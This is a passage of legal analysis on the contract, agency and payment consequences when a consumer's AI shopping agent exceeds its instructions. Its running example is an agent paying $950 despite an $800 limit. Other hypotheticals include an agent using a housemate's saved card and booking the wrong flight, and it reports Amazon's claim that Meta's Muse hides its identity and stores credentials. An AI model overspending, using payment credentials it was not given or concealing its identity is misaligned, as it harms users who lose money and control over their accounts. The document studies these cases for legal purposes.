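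On August 18, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, according to FindLaw. The court rejected Amazon's latest bid on September 10 and left the ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Back in the district court, Amazon filed an amended complaint on September 21 that relies more on contract law. In it, Amazon accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that evidence from Perplexity's own servers contradicted, according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026).

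Amazon had also begun blocking Meta's assistant, Muse, the evening before. Users who sent Muse to shop there saw a notice that an unauthorized AI agent was violating conditions they had accepted. Amazon complains that Muse does not identify itself and appears to store customers' credentials. When Meta launched Muse, it said the assistant cannot see passwords or payment methods, which are kept in secure storage.

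If the user is the one accessing the store, the user may also be the one breaking its rules. Eric Goldman, in comments published with McCarthy's article, asks whether Amazon could bring claims against Perplexity's users. If the laptop buyer breached the store's conditions, that might justify closing the account, but it would not prove that the buyer had authorized the software to spend $950.

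## Approval after the fact

A user who learns that the AI agent paid $950 may decide that the laptop is worth it and ratify the purchase. The Restatement defines ratification as "the affirmance of a prior act done by another". Ratification gives the act the same effect as if the agent had had actual authority. If the AI agent is only a tool, there is no act "done by another" for the user to ratify.

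Approval usually takes effect from the date of the original act. Article 1453 of the Ottoman Majalla gives later ratification the same effect as earlier authorization. In the article's example, A sells B's property without authority and tells B about it. If B ratifies the sale, the law treats A as having been B's agent from the start. Clause 8/4 of AAOIFI's agency standard, in the text that IM Research reproduces, also dates approval back to the original act, as does section 184 of the German Civil Code unless otherwise provided. If an agent orders a laptop for $950 on the 1st and the user approves the order on the 20th, the user therefore has a contract from the 1st at $950, even if the shop has since cut its price.

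Section 184 protects what the approving person did between the transaction and its approval. If an AI agent sells a user's bicycle online without permission and the user then sells it to a neighbour, the user's later approval of the online sale does not take the bicycle away from the neighbour.

### One dinar and two sheep

Some Islamic jurists deny that later approval can make an unauthorized contract valid. Much of the argument concerns a story about Urwa al-Bariqi, a companion of the Prophet. In the version on Tohed's *Hadith 3384*, the Prophet gave Urwa a dinar to buy a sheep. Urwa bought two, sold one for a dinar, and brought back the other sheep and the dinar. The Prophet prayed for a blessing on Urwa's trading.

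Few principals would complain if an agent departed from instructions by buying two sheep for the price of one. The resale is harder to justify, because the second sheep belonged to the Prophet and Urwa had no instruction to sell anything. Hanafi and Maliki jurists, who treat such a sale as suspended, read the Prophet's blessing as approval after the fact. Most Shi'a jurists also accept an unauthorized sale if the owner later approves it, according to WikiShia's *Bay' al-Fuduli*.

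Shafi'i and Hanbali jurists who reject suspended contracts answer that Urwa must have been a general agent, free to trade with the money, so the sale needed no approval. They point out that Urwa handed over the sheep and took the dinar on the spot, and the Prophet did not object, although nobody may hand over another person's property while a sale awaits the owner's consent. Some have also doubted the report, because the narrator heard it from unnamed members of a tribe.

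Their position rests mainly on a different hadith, in which the Prophet told a trader, Hakim ibn Hizam, not to sell what he did not have. They take this to cover other people's property. A seller who doesn't own the goods may never be able to deliver them, and the *gharar* rules exist to prevent that kind of uncertainty. Hanafis reply that the prohibition concerns final sales on the seller's own account, such as selling goods first and hoping to find them in the market later. A sale that takes effect only if the owner agrees doesn't carry that risk for the owner.

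Opinions also differ within the schools. Lahori's *Ruling on Unauthorized Sale (Bayʿ al-Fuḍūlī)* lists Ahmad ibn Hanbal, after whom the Hanbali school is named, among those who accept later approval.

Urwa's story only weakly supports approving a bad purchase on either reading, because Urwa brought back more than the Prophet had asked for, while the AI agent overspent and gave up the right to a refund. AAOIFI's appendix, also on IM Research, cites the story only as evidence that agency is lawful. The prohibition on selling what one does not have doesn't fit the laptop purchase perfectly either, because the agent was buying, although it did spend the user's money.

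### Who can approve, and how much of the deal

The rules on ratification vary a lot between legal systems. In *Ratification*, DeMott, the chief drafter of the current Restatement, attributes this variation to two aims that can conflict: the principal should be bound only by real consent, and the third party should not suffer unfairly from the principal's later decision.

Consent has to come from the principal, so an AI agent cannot approve its own purchase by answering the shop's emails.

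The principal also needs legal capacity, but legal systems disagree about when. Suppose a 17-year-old's AI agent overspends a week before the user turns 18. French, Belgian and Dutch law require capacity only at the time of approval. American law does too, provided the principal existed when the agent acted. English and Scots law require capacity at both times, so in England, where full capacity begins at 18, the user could not ratify the purchase. DeMott considers the requirement of capacity at both times unwarranted for individuals, because the seller had already committed itself to the deal.

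English law also requires the agent to have claimed to act for somebody, which is why the company in *Keighley* was not liable for the wheat. The current Restatement drops that requirement, but the UNC School of Government's model instruction for North Carolina juries, *Agency—Ratification* (2019), keeps it. If a provider ordered laptops in its own name and forwarded them to its users, a user could ratify the provider's contract with the shop in a state that follows the Restatement, but not under English law.

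Most legal systems require the principal to accept or reject the whole deal. The user cannot keep the laptop for $800 and refuse to pay the other $150, or accept the price and reject the no-refund term, because the merchant never agreed to either contract. Dutch law has an exception that may require the third party to accept a partial approval when doing so would reduce its losses. A principal who ratifies also takes responsibility for how the agent got the deal. If the AI agent had falsely stated that the user was a student, a user who approved the purchase would be responsible for that statement.

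Principals have more freedom to decide whether to release the agent. French and Belgian law let a principal approve the contract while expressly keeping any claims against the agent, and English law allows ratification for one purpose and not another. In the United States, ratification normally releases the agent, but not if the principal approved only to avoid a loss. In the Restatement's example, an agent lends the principal's money without authority and the borrower becomes insolvent. The principal can claim the money in the bankruptcy without releasing the agent. A user who keeps an unwanted laptop bought by an AI agent because nobody will refund it seems to be in much the same position, although the user can recover nothing unless somebody is liable for what the software did.

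### Waiting to see which way the price moves

DeMott compares the power to ratify to an option. If the price of the same laptop rises to $1,000, the user can approve the purchase and be $50 better off than someone buying at the new price. If the price falls to $850, the user can refuse and save $100 by buying elsewhere. The merchant has no matching choice if it must wait for the user's decision, and it may turn away other customers in the meantime.

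Time limits reduce the value of this option. Belgian law sets none, although a long silence can amount to approval there. Some systems apply only the general limitation period for bringing claims, which may last years. England, Scotland and South Africa require ratification within a reasonable time. The Restatement bars ratification once a change in circumstances would make it unfair to the third party. Under the UNC School of Government instruction, a principal who stays silent to take the benefit if the deal turns out well has ratified it. The notes give the example of someone who waits to see whether a share price will rise.

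A principal can also take advantage of silent approval. French, English and American law recognise ratification that the principal never communicated to anyone, so the merchant may have to prove it from the principal's own records. Dutch law requires the principal to tell the third party, while German law accepts a declaration to either the third party or the agent. If a court accepted that a person can make a declaration to software, a German user who typed "fine, keep it" into the shopping app might therefore have approved the purchase without the shop knowing.

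### The merchant's way out

German law gives the merchant two ways to end the uncertainty, both set out in the Federal Ministry of Justice's translation of the code. Under section 178, the merchant can revoke the contract at any time before ratification, unless it knew when the contract was made that the agent lacked authority. It can address the revocation to the agent. Under section 177, it can instead demand that the user decide. The user then has two weeks from receiving the demand, and silence counts as refusal. Once the demand is made, only an answer to the merchant counts, and any approval the user typed into the app earlier loses its effect.

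This is the reverse of the French procedure for checking an agent's authority before a contract, in which silence confirms the authority. An earlier version of the Principles of European Contract Law, a set of model rules, treated a principal's silence as ratification, and a later version treated it as refusal. Refusal is the safer default for consumers, because people often ignore messages from shops.

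AAOIFI's clause 8/2 requires the owner's approval to come before either party revokes the contract. After a revocation, the parties have to make a new contract. "Either party" presumably means the seller and the unauthorized agent, since the owner has not yet approved the contract. If so, once an AI agent detected its mistake and cancelled the order, the user could no longer approve the purchase, even if they wanted the laptop.

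English law is much harder on the merchant because of *Bolton Partners v. Lambert*, an 1889 Court of Appeal decision. *The Rule in Bolton v. Lambert* (Tamaki, 1941) gives the dates. On December 8, 1886, Lambert offered to take a lease from the company. On December 14 a director accepted in the company's name, without authority. Lambert tried to withdraw the offer on January 13, complaining of misrepresentation, and the board approved the acceptance ten days later. The court held Lambert to the lease because the ratification took effect from December 14, so the contract was treated as already binding by January 13.

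The decision had critics from the start. Lord Justice Fry pointed out that a stranger's interference could leave someone with neither a contract nor the right to withdraw an offer. Mr Justice North, who felt obliged to follow the case, protested that a person dealing with an unauthorized agent was worse off than one dealing directly with the principal, and was bound while the principal remained free. In 1900 Lord Lindley, who had been one of the judges in *Bolton*, gave a Privy Council opinion that reserved the right to reconsider the rule. In Scotland, Walker (2022) names Laura Macgregor as the leading critic.

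A later case illustrates how far the rule can go. A man called Vilmar sold wheat in someone else's name because the buyers had refused to deal with him on his own account, and he meant to keep the profit. When the market fell, the buyers suspected the truth and refused to perform. The supposed principal then ratified the sale at Vilmar's request, and the court enforced it against the buyers.

*Bolton* has some merit, because Lambert believed that he had a contract and the ruling held him only to what he thought he had agreed. A note in the *Columbia Law Review*, which Tamaki cites, similarly argued that a third party in this position does not intend their consent to lapse after a while, as an ordinary offer would. But Lambert could not have enforced the lease during those weeks if the company had preferred to walk away. The American rule seems fairer because it lets the third party withdraw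 at any time before ratification, apparently even if they knew that the agent had no authority.

English judges have limited the rule. The third party can withdraw if the acceptance was expressly subject to the principal's approval, or if the agent agrees to cancel. Approval must also come in time. In an 1890 case, a supplier offered to supply a hospital board with eggs from September 30. The board's clerk accepted without the necessary seal, and two days later the supplier withdrew because of a mistake in the price. The board formally approved the acceptance on October 6. Lord Justice Fry held that this was too late, because a reasonable time for approval could not extend past the date the supply was due to begin. Another judge refused to let an owner ratify a fire insurance policy once the owner knew of the fire.

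| Law | Can the merchant withdraw before approval? | How long does the user have? |
|---|---|---|
| England | Only if the agent agrees to cancel or the deal was subject to approval | A reasonable time |
| American Restatement | Yes | Until approval would be unfair to the merchant |
| Germany | Yes, unless it knew that the agent lacked authority | Two weeks after the merchant demands an answer |
| Netherlands | Yes, but not to get a better deal elsewhere | A reasonable period after a demand |
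| AAOIFI | Yes | No fixed period |

Suppose a shortage raises the laptop's price to $1,100 before the merchant ships it, and the merchant learns about the $800 limit. In the United States or Germany, it could cancel and sell the laptop to someone else. An English merchant that cancelled could still have to sell the user the laptop for $950 if the user approved promptly. It would do better to ask the AI agent to agree to a cancellation, or to make every order from software subject to the user's confirmation.

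### What the user has to know

Ratification requires knowledge of the material facts, and this condition will probably decide most disputes about AI agents. The Ninth Circuit's model instruction *Ratification* (2025) requires a conscious and affirmative decision made with full knowledge of all relevant events. California applies the knowledge requirement equally to express and implied ratification, according to a 1959 decision quoted in Justia's *CACI No. 3710. Ratification*. The California Civil Code's *Section 2314* allows a principal to rescind a ratification made with imperfect knowledge of the material facts.

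For the laptop, the material facts surely include the $950 price and probably the no-refund term. The user already knows about the $800 limit, so once they learn the price, they know that the agent exceeded it.

Under the UNC School of Government's jury instruction, the principal, here the user, has no duty to investigate these facts or even make a reasonable inquiry. But jurors may find that the principal knew the facts if a person of ordinary intelligence would have worked them out. For example, a user who saw a card balance drop by $950 on the day a laptop arrived cannot plausibly claim ignorance.

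A merchant might argue that the user knew whatever the AI agent knew, because the law generally attributes to a principal what an agent learns on the job. The American Law Institute describes an Eleventh Circuit decision that applied this principle, under section 5.03 of the Restatement, to a manufacturer's purchase terms. But the court limited the principle to knowledge gained within the scope of the agent's authority, and the $950 purchase was outside that scope. The argument would also make the knowledge requirement pointless, since an agent practically always knows what it has just done and the principal would therefore count as fully informed of the unauthorized act as soon as it happened.

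It is less clear whether blanket approval counts as ratification. Under the Malaysian rules that Yaacob describes, a principal can ratify without full knowledge if they intend to adopt the contract whatever the facts may be. But DeMott considers open-ended consent ineffective because it does not identify the act the principal is approving. Someone who taps "approve everything my assistant bought this month" might be bound under the Malaysian rule. Even then, the merchant should have to show that the user deliberately took the risk of an overspend, which is hard to infer from a button the provider designed.

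### Keeping, ignoring, paying and clicking

The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit expects ratification to apply to AI agents when a principal knowingly accepts the benefits of an unauthorized act. Few users will explicitly ratify a transaction, so most arguments will be about whether their ordinary conduct counts as ratification.

Keeping the goods is the most obvious example. Under the Louisiana Legislature's *Art. 1843. Ratification* (1984), a person tacitly ratifies an obligation by accepting its benefit while knowing about the obligation. Learning about it too late to return the benefit does not count. In the Arkansas Supreme Court's *Martin v. Hickman* (1897), Martin sent Clary to buy back a property for $75 and the cancellation of a debt. Hickman, the seller, said that Clary had also promised that Martin would pay a $147 note. Martin had already resold the property when he first heard of the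 promise, about eighteen months after the deal. The court held that keeping the benefit was not ratification, because Martin could no longer give the property back. By the same reasoning, a user who learns that a grocery order was overpriced only after eating the food has not approved the price.

An unopened notice gives the user no knowledge of the transaction, even if it states the price correctly. Evidence that the user read the notice can be decisive. In *IO Moonwalkers v. Banc of America Merchant Services* (2018), a North Carolina court found that a company had ratified contracts after it received and reviewed them through the e-signature service DocuSign, then accepted the services for several months. Such records are less reliable when an AI agent reads the user's email, because a log may show that a message was opened but not whether the user or the agent opened it. Frankfurt Kurnit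 considers it unsettled whether consumers receive notice when their AI agent handles a business's disclosures.

Failing to dispute a card charge is, by itself, weak evidence of approval. Many people pay their card bill automatically and never read it. Someone who did read it would know the price but not the refund terms, and might have been waiting for the provider to fix the problem. Accepting compensation shouldn't automatically count as approval either. In *Siener v. Zeff* (2008), a Colorado lawyer settled a client's injury claim for $25,000 without permission and stole the money. The client recovered $25,000 from a fund for victims of dishonest lawyers, and the insurer argued that this ratified the settlement. The court would not find ratification without more facts, because nothing in the paperwork indicated that taking the fund's money would approve what the lawyer had done. A user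 who accepts a $150 credit from the provider is in a similar position.

Whether a user ratifies a purchase by clicking "OK" on a summary depends on what the summary contains. "Your laptop has been ordered" doesn't tell the user that the agent overspent, so the click approves at most a purchase within the limit. "Your laptop cost $950, which is $150 over your limit, and you cannot return it" gives the material facts, and a user who then clicks "Keep" has ratified. Claiming not to have meant to give up any rights would not help that user, since the North Carolina instruction requires only words or conduct that reasonably tend to show an intention to ratify.

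A person who first welcomes an unauthorized deal can also face a dispute over whether they approved it. Estates Gazette's *OPM Property Services Ltd v Venner and others* describes an English owner who was pleased to hear that a solicitor had sold her property without her knowledge, but then refused to honour the contract. The case raised both the solicitor's authority and the effect of her first reaction, and the buyer's claim succeeded. A message saying "Great, it's here!" would be much weaker evidence of approval from a laptop buyer who has not yet seen the price.

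Even without ratification, a user who misleads the merchant may be unable to deny the purchase. Section 2.05 of the Restatement, as Open Casebook reproduces it, can make a person liable for failing to correct a belief that they know may lead others to change their position. Suppose the merchant writes to the user that it will turn away another buyer because it thinks the user wants the laptop. A user who reads the message and says nothing could be liable if the merchant reasonably relies on that silence. A user who never read the message would not normally be liable on this basis.

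### Three weeks with the laptop

Suppose the user has worked on the laptop every day for three weeks, believing until this morning that it cost $790. Using it without knowing the real price is not approval, although the merchant might claim compensation for the wear. But the user has to object soon, because another week of use after learning the price would look like a decision to keep the laptop.

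A user who saw the $950 price and the refund terms on the first day, set up the laptop and said nothing has probably ratified the whole contract at common law. The case is closer if the user knew only the price. They may have kept the laptop to try it out, thinking they had 30 days to return it, and could argue after discovering the no-refund term that they had never approved the actual deal.

If the user complained on the first day and the merchant refused to take the laptop back, leaving it in its box would not show approval. Using it is riskier, but a user who has just lost $950 may not be able to afford another computer for work. A court could reasonably see that use as necessity rather than approval, especially if the user kept offering to return the laptop.

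After three weeks, the contract still needs the owner's approval under AAOIFI's standard. Lahori describes an owner who learns of the deal, accepts it and keeps it, which suggests that use without knowledge of the deal is not enough in Islamic law either.

In Germany, if the merchant demands a decision on the third day and the user doesn't reply, the law treats the purchase as refused on the seventeenth day. A message on the twenty-first day saying "I'll keep it" is too late, and the merchant can ask for the laptop back or name a new price.

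## Undoing a purchase for error or by cancelling it

Even if a user has to accept the $950 laptop order as their own, for example because a court treats the software as a tool, they may still be able to get out of the contract. Some laws let a buyer undo a purchase made by mistake, and others let consumers cancel without giving a reason. The drafters of these laws mostly had in mind human buyers who mistype an order or come to regret it, and software that chooses badly doesn't quite fit either description.

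### Whether a bad choice is an error

If a user types $8,000 instead of $800 and the AI agent spends $5,000, the user made the error. If a software fault changes an order for one laptop to eleven before it reaches the merchant, the software introduced the error after the user gave a correct instruction. The $950 laptop purchase is harder to classify, because the AI agent may have processed the limit correctly and still ranked buying at that price above not buying. In that case, the order contained the price the software had selected.

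A person who did the same would have made a bad decision, and contract law rarely undoes bad decisions. But the user never decided to pay $950. The order looks like a garbled message when compared with the user's instruction, but it contains no mistake when compared with the software's own output. Much of the disagreement below is about which comparison applies under a given law.

### Unexpected actions under the Model Law

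Under the Model Law's optional article 8, the merchant can't rely on an order if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the merchant knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it. The rule doesn't require an error. UNCITRAL explains in its guide that the article covers a system that works as designed but produces a surprising result, as well as programming faults, transmission faults and interference by outsiders.

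The first condition is objective, so this particular user's expectations don't matter. Relevant factors include the type of transaction, trade practice and any information the user received about how the system works, although the guide acknowledges that the user may not have understood that information. The guide defines an action as unexpected if the party, knowing about it from the start, would have refused the contract or agreed only on fundamentally different terms. An order $150 over a firm limit could well meet that definition.

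This condition may become harder to meet as people learn that AI agents overspend. A merchant could point to an AI provider's warning that its assistant makes mistakes. The user's best reply is that such a warning doesn't lead people to expect the software to ignore a numerical spending limit.

The second condition is harder for the laptop buyer to meet, because the merchant had no reason to think anything was wrong unless the order included a signed mandate with the $800 cap.

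A successful claim under article 8 can defeat the whole contract or just a particular term. A user who accepted the price but not the refund terms could therefore challenge the no-refund clause alone, if both conditions were met for that clause. But the article applies only "unless otherwise agreed", so a merchant might exclude it in its standard terms, subject to consumer law.

### The European model rules

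The European Law Institute, which drafts model laws, has gone further in protecting consumers. Its *ELI Publishes Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants* (2025) announced 25 articles on AI agents that consumers use, which the institute calls digital assistants. Article 22 limits how far an assistant's actions are attributed to the consumer if the assistant deviates from reasonable expectations, according to the institute's *ELI DACC Model Rules Webinar II* (2025).

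Under UNCITRAL's article 8, the order remains the user's act but the merchant cannot rely on it, whereas under article 22 the order may not be the consumer's act at all. The institute's summary bases the test on the assistant's behaviour and does not mention the merchant's knowledge. If that reading is right, the laptop buyer has a much better chance under article 22, since few people would expect software to exceed a stated maximum.

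That protection would come partly at the merchant's expense. Sophia Tang, a law professor at Wuhan University, raised concerns at the webinar about fairness to traders when assistants behave unpredictably. She also questioned whether the rules differ from agency law, even though the institute calls assistants tools. Her doubt seems justified, because a rule that frees users when software does something they could not have expected works much like a limit on an agent's authority. Dirk Staudenmayer of the European Commission warned that some of the institute's provisions might go too far and undermine innovation.

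The European Law Institute had earlier been stricter with consumers. The *ELI Interim Report on EU Consumer Law and Automated Decision Making* attributed even an assistant's entirely unanticipated decisions to the consumer, who could then claim against the provider for supplying a faulty assistant. It relied on a phone notification that would announce the coming purchase and give the consumer a brief time to object before the contract became binding.

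Article 6 of the final rules keeps a version of this idea. Suppliers must build in a step for confirming or objecting to a purchase, or let consumers opt out entirely. A right to object keeps automatic buying more convenient than a confirmation step does, because the purchase goes ahead if the consumer does nothing.

The institute is working with UNCITRAL on standard contract terms, in a project called *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting and Digital Assistants*. Such terms could matter a lot in states that adopt article 8, because the parties can agree to change its rules.

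### A chance to correct the order

Section 10 of the American Uniform Electronic Transactions Act lets individuals avoid the result of an error they make while dealing with another person's electronic agent, such as a merchant's automated checkout, if that software provided no opportunity to prevent or correct the error. A contract cannot remove this right.

The individual must promptly tell the merchant on learning of the error and take reasonable steps to return the goods. They must not have used the goods or received any benefit from them, so someone who has worked on the laptop for three weeks can no longer undo the purchase this way.

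The laptop buyer has a more basic problem, because the section covers an error "made by the individual", and the buyer made none. The buyer could argue that if the law treats the software's order as theirs, it should treat the software's error the same way. That would be consistent, but it stretches a provision about human mistakes to cover software. Most checkouts also show the total before payment, so the merchant could reply that it gave the AI agent a chance to correct the price and the agent did not use it.

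The section helps customers more when the merchant supplies the AI agent. Suppose a customer means to set an $800 limit but tells a store's own shopping assistant to spend up to $8,000, and the assistant orders a $5,000 laptop without showing the total. The customer made the error while dealing with the store's software and had no chance to correct it, so the customer can undo the purchase by acting promptly. A store that doesn't want its automated sales undone therefore has a good reason to show customers a summary before placing the order.

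The general law of mistake governs errors outside these rules. The outcome usually depends on what the other party knew, which is a difficult question when both parties are using software.

### Trades at 250 times the market price

The best-known answer comes from the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it through its own software. On April 13, 2017, Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to make related changes to the program that collected prices from other exchanges. Because Quoine normally placed most of the orders that kept the market active, this oversight caused the supply of orders to gradually shrink.

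On April 19, the exchange's system treated two customers who had traded with borrowed money as unable to cover their loans. It automatically bought the cryptocurrency ether for them at the best available price, which came from B2C2. Maxime Boonen, a director of B2C2, had programmed a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether so that the company's software would keep running if it found too few orders. The market price was about 0.04 bitcoin.

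B2C2 sold about 309 ether for more than 3,000 bitcoin in thirteen trades at around 250 times the market rate. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

A majority of the court held that the trades were valid contracts. In Singapore, one party's mistake about a fundamental term makes a contract void if the other party actually knew about the mistake. If the other party only should have known, and also behaved unconscionably, the contract is voidable. Nobody at B2C2 was watching the trades, so the judges considered what Boonen knew from when he wrote the program until the trades took place. They asked whether he knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken trader would accept the fallback price, and whether he had set out to exploit that. They concluded that he had not, and accepted that he chose the price mainly to protect B2C2.

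The majority also found no mistake about a term. The two customers had wrongly assumed that the exchange would work properly, but the programs had traded as designed. The judges relied on *Smith v Hughes*, an 1871 English case about a racehorse trainer who bought new oats believing they were old. The buyer's wrong belief did not undo the sale, even if the seller knew about it, unless the seller also knew that the buyer thought the contract promised old oats.

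Jonathan Mance dissented. He wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords", and would have asked what a reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have thought. He considered it obvious that such a trader would have seen that something had gone wrong. Boonen, B2C2's director, had himself emailed Quoine the next morning about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Mance's result seems fairer on these facts, since B2C2 kept a windfall that its own director had put down to a breakdown. The majority's answer is that traders who choose automatic dealing, without reserving a right to review the results, have accepted the terms on which their programs trade.

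Neither approach helps the laptop buyer. The buyer assumed that the AI agent would respect the limit, much as the two customers assumed that the exchange would work. Under Mance's test, a reasonable merchant would see nothing strange in selling a $900 laptop for $950, but would find a price of $9,500 strange.

It is also unclear how far the majority's test applies to AI agents. The court emphasized that both programs were deterministic, meaning the same input always produced the same output, so it made sense to examine the programmer's intentions. The developers of a language model probably had no view about this laptop. But a merchant's intentions could still matter. If the merchant wrote a checkout program that raised the price late in the process because it expected AI agents not to notice, that would come close to the deliberate exploitation the majority was looking for.

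### Avoiding a contract in Germany

German law is more generous to the mistaken party. Under section 119 of the Civil Code, a person can avoid a declaration if they were wrong about its content or did not mean to declare that content, and would not have made the declaration had they understood the situation. The other party need not have known about the mistake. Section 120 applies the same rule to declarations that a person or system transmits incorrectly.

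In 2005 Germany's Federal Court of Justice applied these rules to an online shop that meant to sell a laptop for €2,650. A software fault listed it for €245, and a customer ordered it at that price. The court let the shop avoid the contract, treating the fault much like an error in transmission.

The laptop buyer could argue that the AI agent similarly turned a maximum of $800 into an order at $950. The merchant would reply that the software accurately transmitted its own choice. German law generally doesn't allow avoidance for a mistake in the reasoning behind a declaration, such as an internal miscalculation the other party didn't know about. The buyer's argument seems strongest when they gave a price and the order contains a higher one. It is much weaker if they left the price to the software and now think it chose badly.

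To avoid the contract, the user must act without undue delay after discovering the mistake. Under section 122, the user must also compensate the merchant for losses from relying on the contract, which may include shipping costs or a lost sale to someone else. The compensation cannot exceed what the merchant would have gained from a valid contract. If the merchant can resell the laptop as new for $900, that limit should be about $50. The user owes nothing if the merchant knew or should have known about the mistake.

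### Fourteen days to withdraw

A consumer in the European Union often doesn't need to prove a mistake to undo an online purchase. The Consumer Rights Directive gives people who buy from a trader online 14 days to withdraw without giving a reason. For goods, the period normally runs from delivery. The trader must refund the price and the standard delivery charge. The consumer usually pays to send the goods back, and must also pay for any loss in value caused by using them more than needed to try them out.

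A no-refund term cannot take away the right to withdraw. The laptop buyer could therefore return the laptop and recover the $950, which makes withdrawal the easiest way to undo the purchase. Someone who has had the laptop for three weeks is normally too late, but the consumer gets up to 12 more months if the trader failed to explain the right. The European Law Institute concluded in its interim report that consumers should not lose any protection because they used a digital assistant.

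If AI agents often buy the wrong thing, merchants may find this unfair because they will bear part of the cost of returns caused by other companies' software. The institute decided against an extra grace period for automated purchases, partly because it would often overlap with the existing right. The institute preferred to review the list of exceptions.

The right to cancel does not cover goods made to the consumer's specifications, sealed software that the consumer has opened, or hotel rooms and car rentals for specific dates. An AI agent that had a name engraved on the laptop might therefore remove the user's right to return it. American law has no general equivalent for online purchases, so the no-refund term matters much more there.

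### The Islamic options

Islamic law has its own rights to cancel a contract, called options. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Impact on Electronic Contracts*, Al-Jawari (2026) argues that software has no independent will in Islamic law and that its acts are attributed to those who program it, operate it or benefit from it. If that makes the user the buyer, the user should also have the buyer's options. In *The Impact of Contracting through an Intelligent Agent*, Salih examines three of these options and warns about losses from algorithmic decisions and from "the absence of accurate human perception at the time of contracting".

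The first is the option of stipulation. Article 300 of the Ottoman Majalla lets the parties agree that one or both may cancel within a fixed period. The laptop was sold on terms that ruled out cancelling, so this option helps only if the AI agent has bargained for it or chosen a seller that offers it.

The option of inspection doesn't depend on agreement. Under article 320, someone who buys goods without seeing them may cancel on seeing them. Article 333 treats an inspection by an agent for purchase as the principal's own, but under article 334 an inspection by a messenger who only collects the goods does not end the buyer's option. A user would therefore be more likely to keep the option if the software were something less than an agent. Even if it were an agent, reading a product page is hardly an inspection. Salih is concerned about this gap in human perception.

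For a new laptop, however, the merchant has a good argument that a user who has already seen the model in a shop may have no option left. Under article 324, seeing a sample is enough for goods sold by sample, and new laptops of the same model are much alike. The option would be more useful for a used laptop, since scratches and battery wear can differ from one to the next.

The third option, which Salih calls the option of deception, concerns gross overpricing. The $950 price is just high enough to count as flagrant under the Majalla. But article 356 does not let an ordinary buyer cancel for that reason alone, and article 357 requires deceit by the other party, whereas the merchant only stated its price. The user would have a better case if the product page had falsely described the laptop as a more powerful version and the software had relied on that description.

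Salih urges legislators to update electronic transaction laws in line with Islamic jurisprudence. A useful first step would be to settle whether software can inspect goods for a buyer.

### A flight for the wrong weekend

Suppose a user asks an AI agent for a flight on the first weekend in June, and it books a non-refundable seat for the second weekend at a fair price. The European right of withdrawal would solve the laptop problem but not this one, because most of the Consumer Rights Directive does not apply to passenger transport. The rules on overpricing do not help either, because the price is fair.

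The mistake is easier to show than in the laptop example, because the date is plainly a term of the contract and nobody expects software to choose a different weekend. But an airline that receives an ordinary booking cannot tell which weekend the user wanted. The user would probably fail under UNCITRAL's article 8 and under the approach in *Quoine*, unless the order also stated the dates the user had asked for. Article 22 of the European model rules looks more promising.

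If the user booked through the airline's own assistant, the airline received the correct request. The user could then cite the airline's own records as proof that they never agreed to the second weekend.

A German user has a reasonable argument for avoidance, but the cost could depend on when they discover the mistake. Months before departure, the airline can probably resell the seat. The day before, the airline may be able to show that it turned away another passenger, and the compensation could approach the full fare.

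In the United States, the simplest way to undo a purchase is to use a Department of Transportation rule for flights booked at least seven days before departure. Airlines must either hold a reservation at the quoted fare for 24 hours without payment or let the customer cancel within 24 hours without penalty. A user who cancels within that time may therefore get a full refund without proving that anyone made an error. The rule does not bind travel agencies, so the user could lose this protection if the AI agent booked through a travel website.

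## Getting the money back from a bank or card issuer

A merchant that believes the sale was valid may refuse to return the $950. The user can then ask the bank or card issuer for the money, but payment law governs that claim and has its own test of what the user authorized.

### An unauthorized contract and an unauthorized payment

Payment law determines whether the user or the bank bears the cost of a payment that has already left the account. It is separate from the contract law that governs what the user and the merchant owe each other, so the same purchase can be unauthorized under one and authorized under the other.

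If the software paid for the laptop by debit card in the United States, the bank can refuse a refund because the user gave the software the means to pay. The bank can refuse even though a court applying agency law might find that the contract never bound the user. The user may have a good claim against the merchant, but has to pursue it while the merchant holds the money.

The reverse can happen if the user tells the bank, but not the merchant, that the AI agent may no longer make payments. Suppose a debit for a second laptop goes through anyway. The bank should have to refund it if the user doesn't keep the laptop. But the merchant didn't know about the cancellation, so it may still be able to rely on apparent authority and demand the price again.

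Even a purchase within the limit can involve an unauthorized payment. If the agent buys the laptop for $790 but pays with a housemate's card that it found in a shared browser, the user has a valid contract and owes the merchant $790. The housemate, who never let anyone use the card, can ask the bank for a refund.

### Debit payments and Regulation E

Regulation E covers debit card payments and most other electronic transfers from US consumers' accounts. The version in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) defines an unauthorized transfer as one that somebody else starts "without actual authority" and that brings the consumer "no benefit". The laptop buyer could argue that the software had no actual authority to spend $950. The bank could reply that the buyer benefited by receiving a laptop worth $900, which is a good answer unless the buyer has returned it.

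An exclusion makes most of that argument irrelevant. A transfer is not unauthorized if the consumer furnished the access device to the person who made the transfer, unless the consumer had already told the bank that transfers by that person were no longer authorized. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1005.2 Definitions*, published with official comments, counts debit cards, PINs and "other means" of initiating a transfer as access devices. The underlying statute, in OpenJurist's *15 USC 1693a*, similarly refers to a "card, code, or other means of access". A card number saved in a shopping app very probably qualifies as an access device.

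The $800 limit therefore doesn't protect the user against the bank. In *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, an analysis for the law firm Goodwin Procter, Ximeng Tang (2026) also reads the rule as presuming that an agent's transfers are authorized once the consumer has given it credentials, even if the agent goes beyond what the consumer intended. Switching off the agent in the provider's app doesn't help either, because the user has to notify the bank.

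The user loses even if the exclusion covers only giving the card to a person and software is not a person. The copy of the regulation on Lexaris does define a person as a natural person or an organization, but an unauthorized transfer must also come from a person other than the consumer. If the software is only the user's tool, no other person made the transfer, and if the provider made it, the user had furnished the card to the provider.

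The user's position might be better if the bank itself had agreed to block payments above $800 made with that credential and then let $950 through. Regulation E also treats an incorrect transfer as an error that the bank must correct. It is unclear whether a payment that exceeds the cap is "incorrect", but the user's complaint would at least concern the bank's own conduct.

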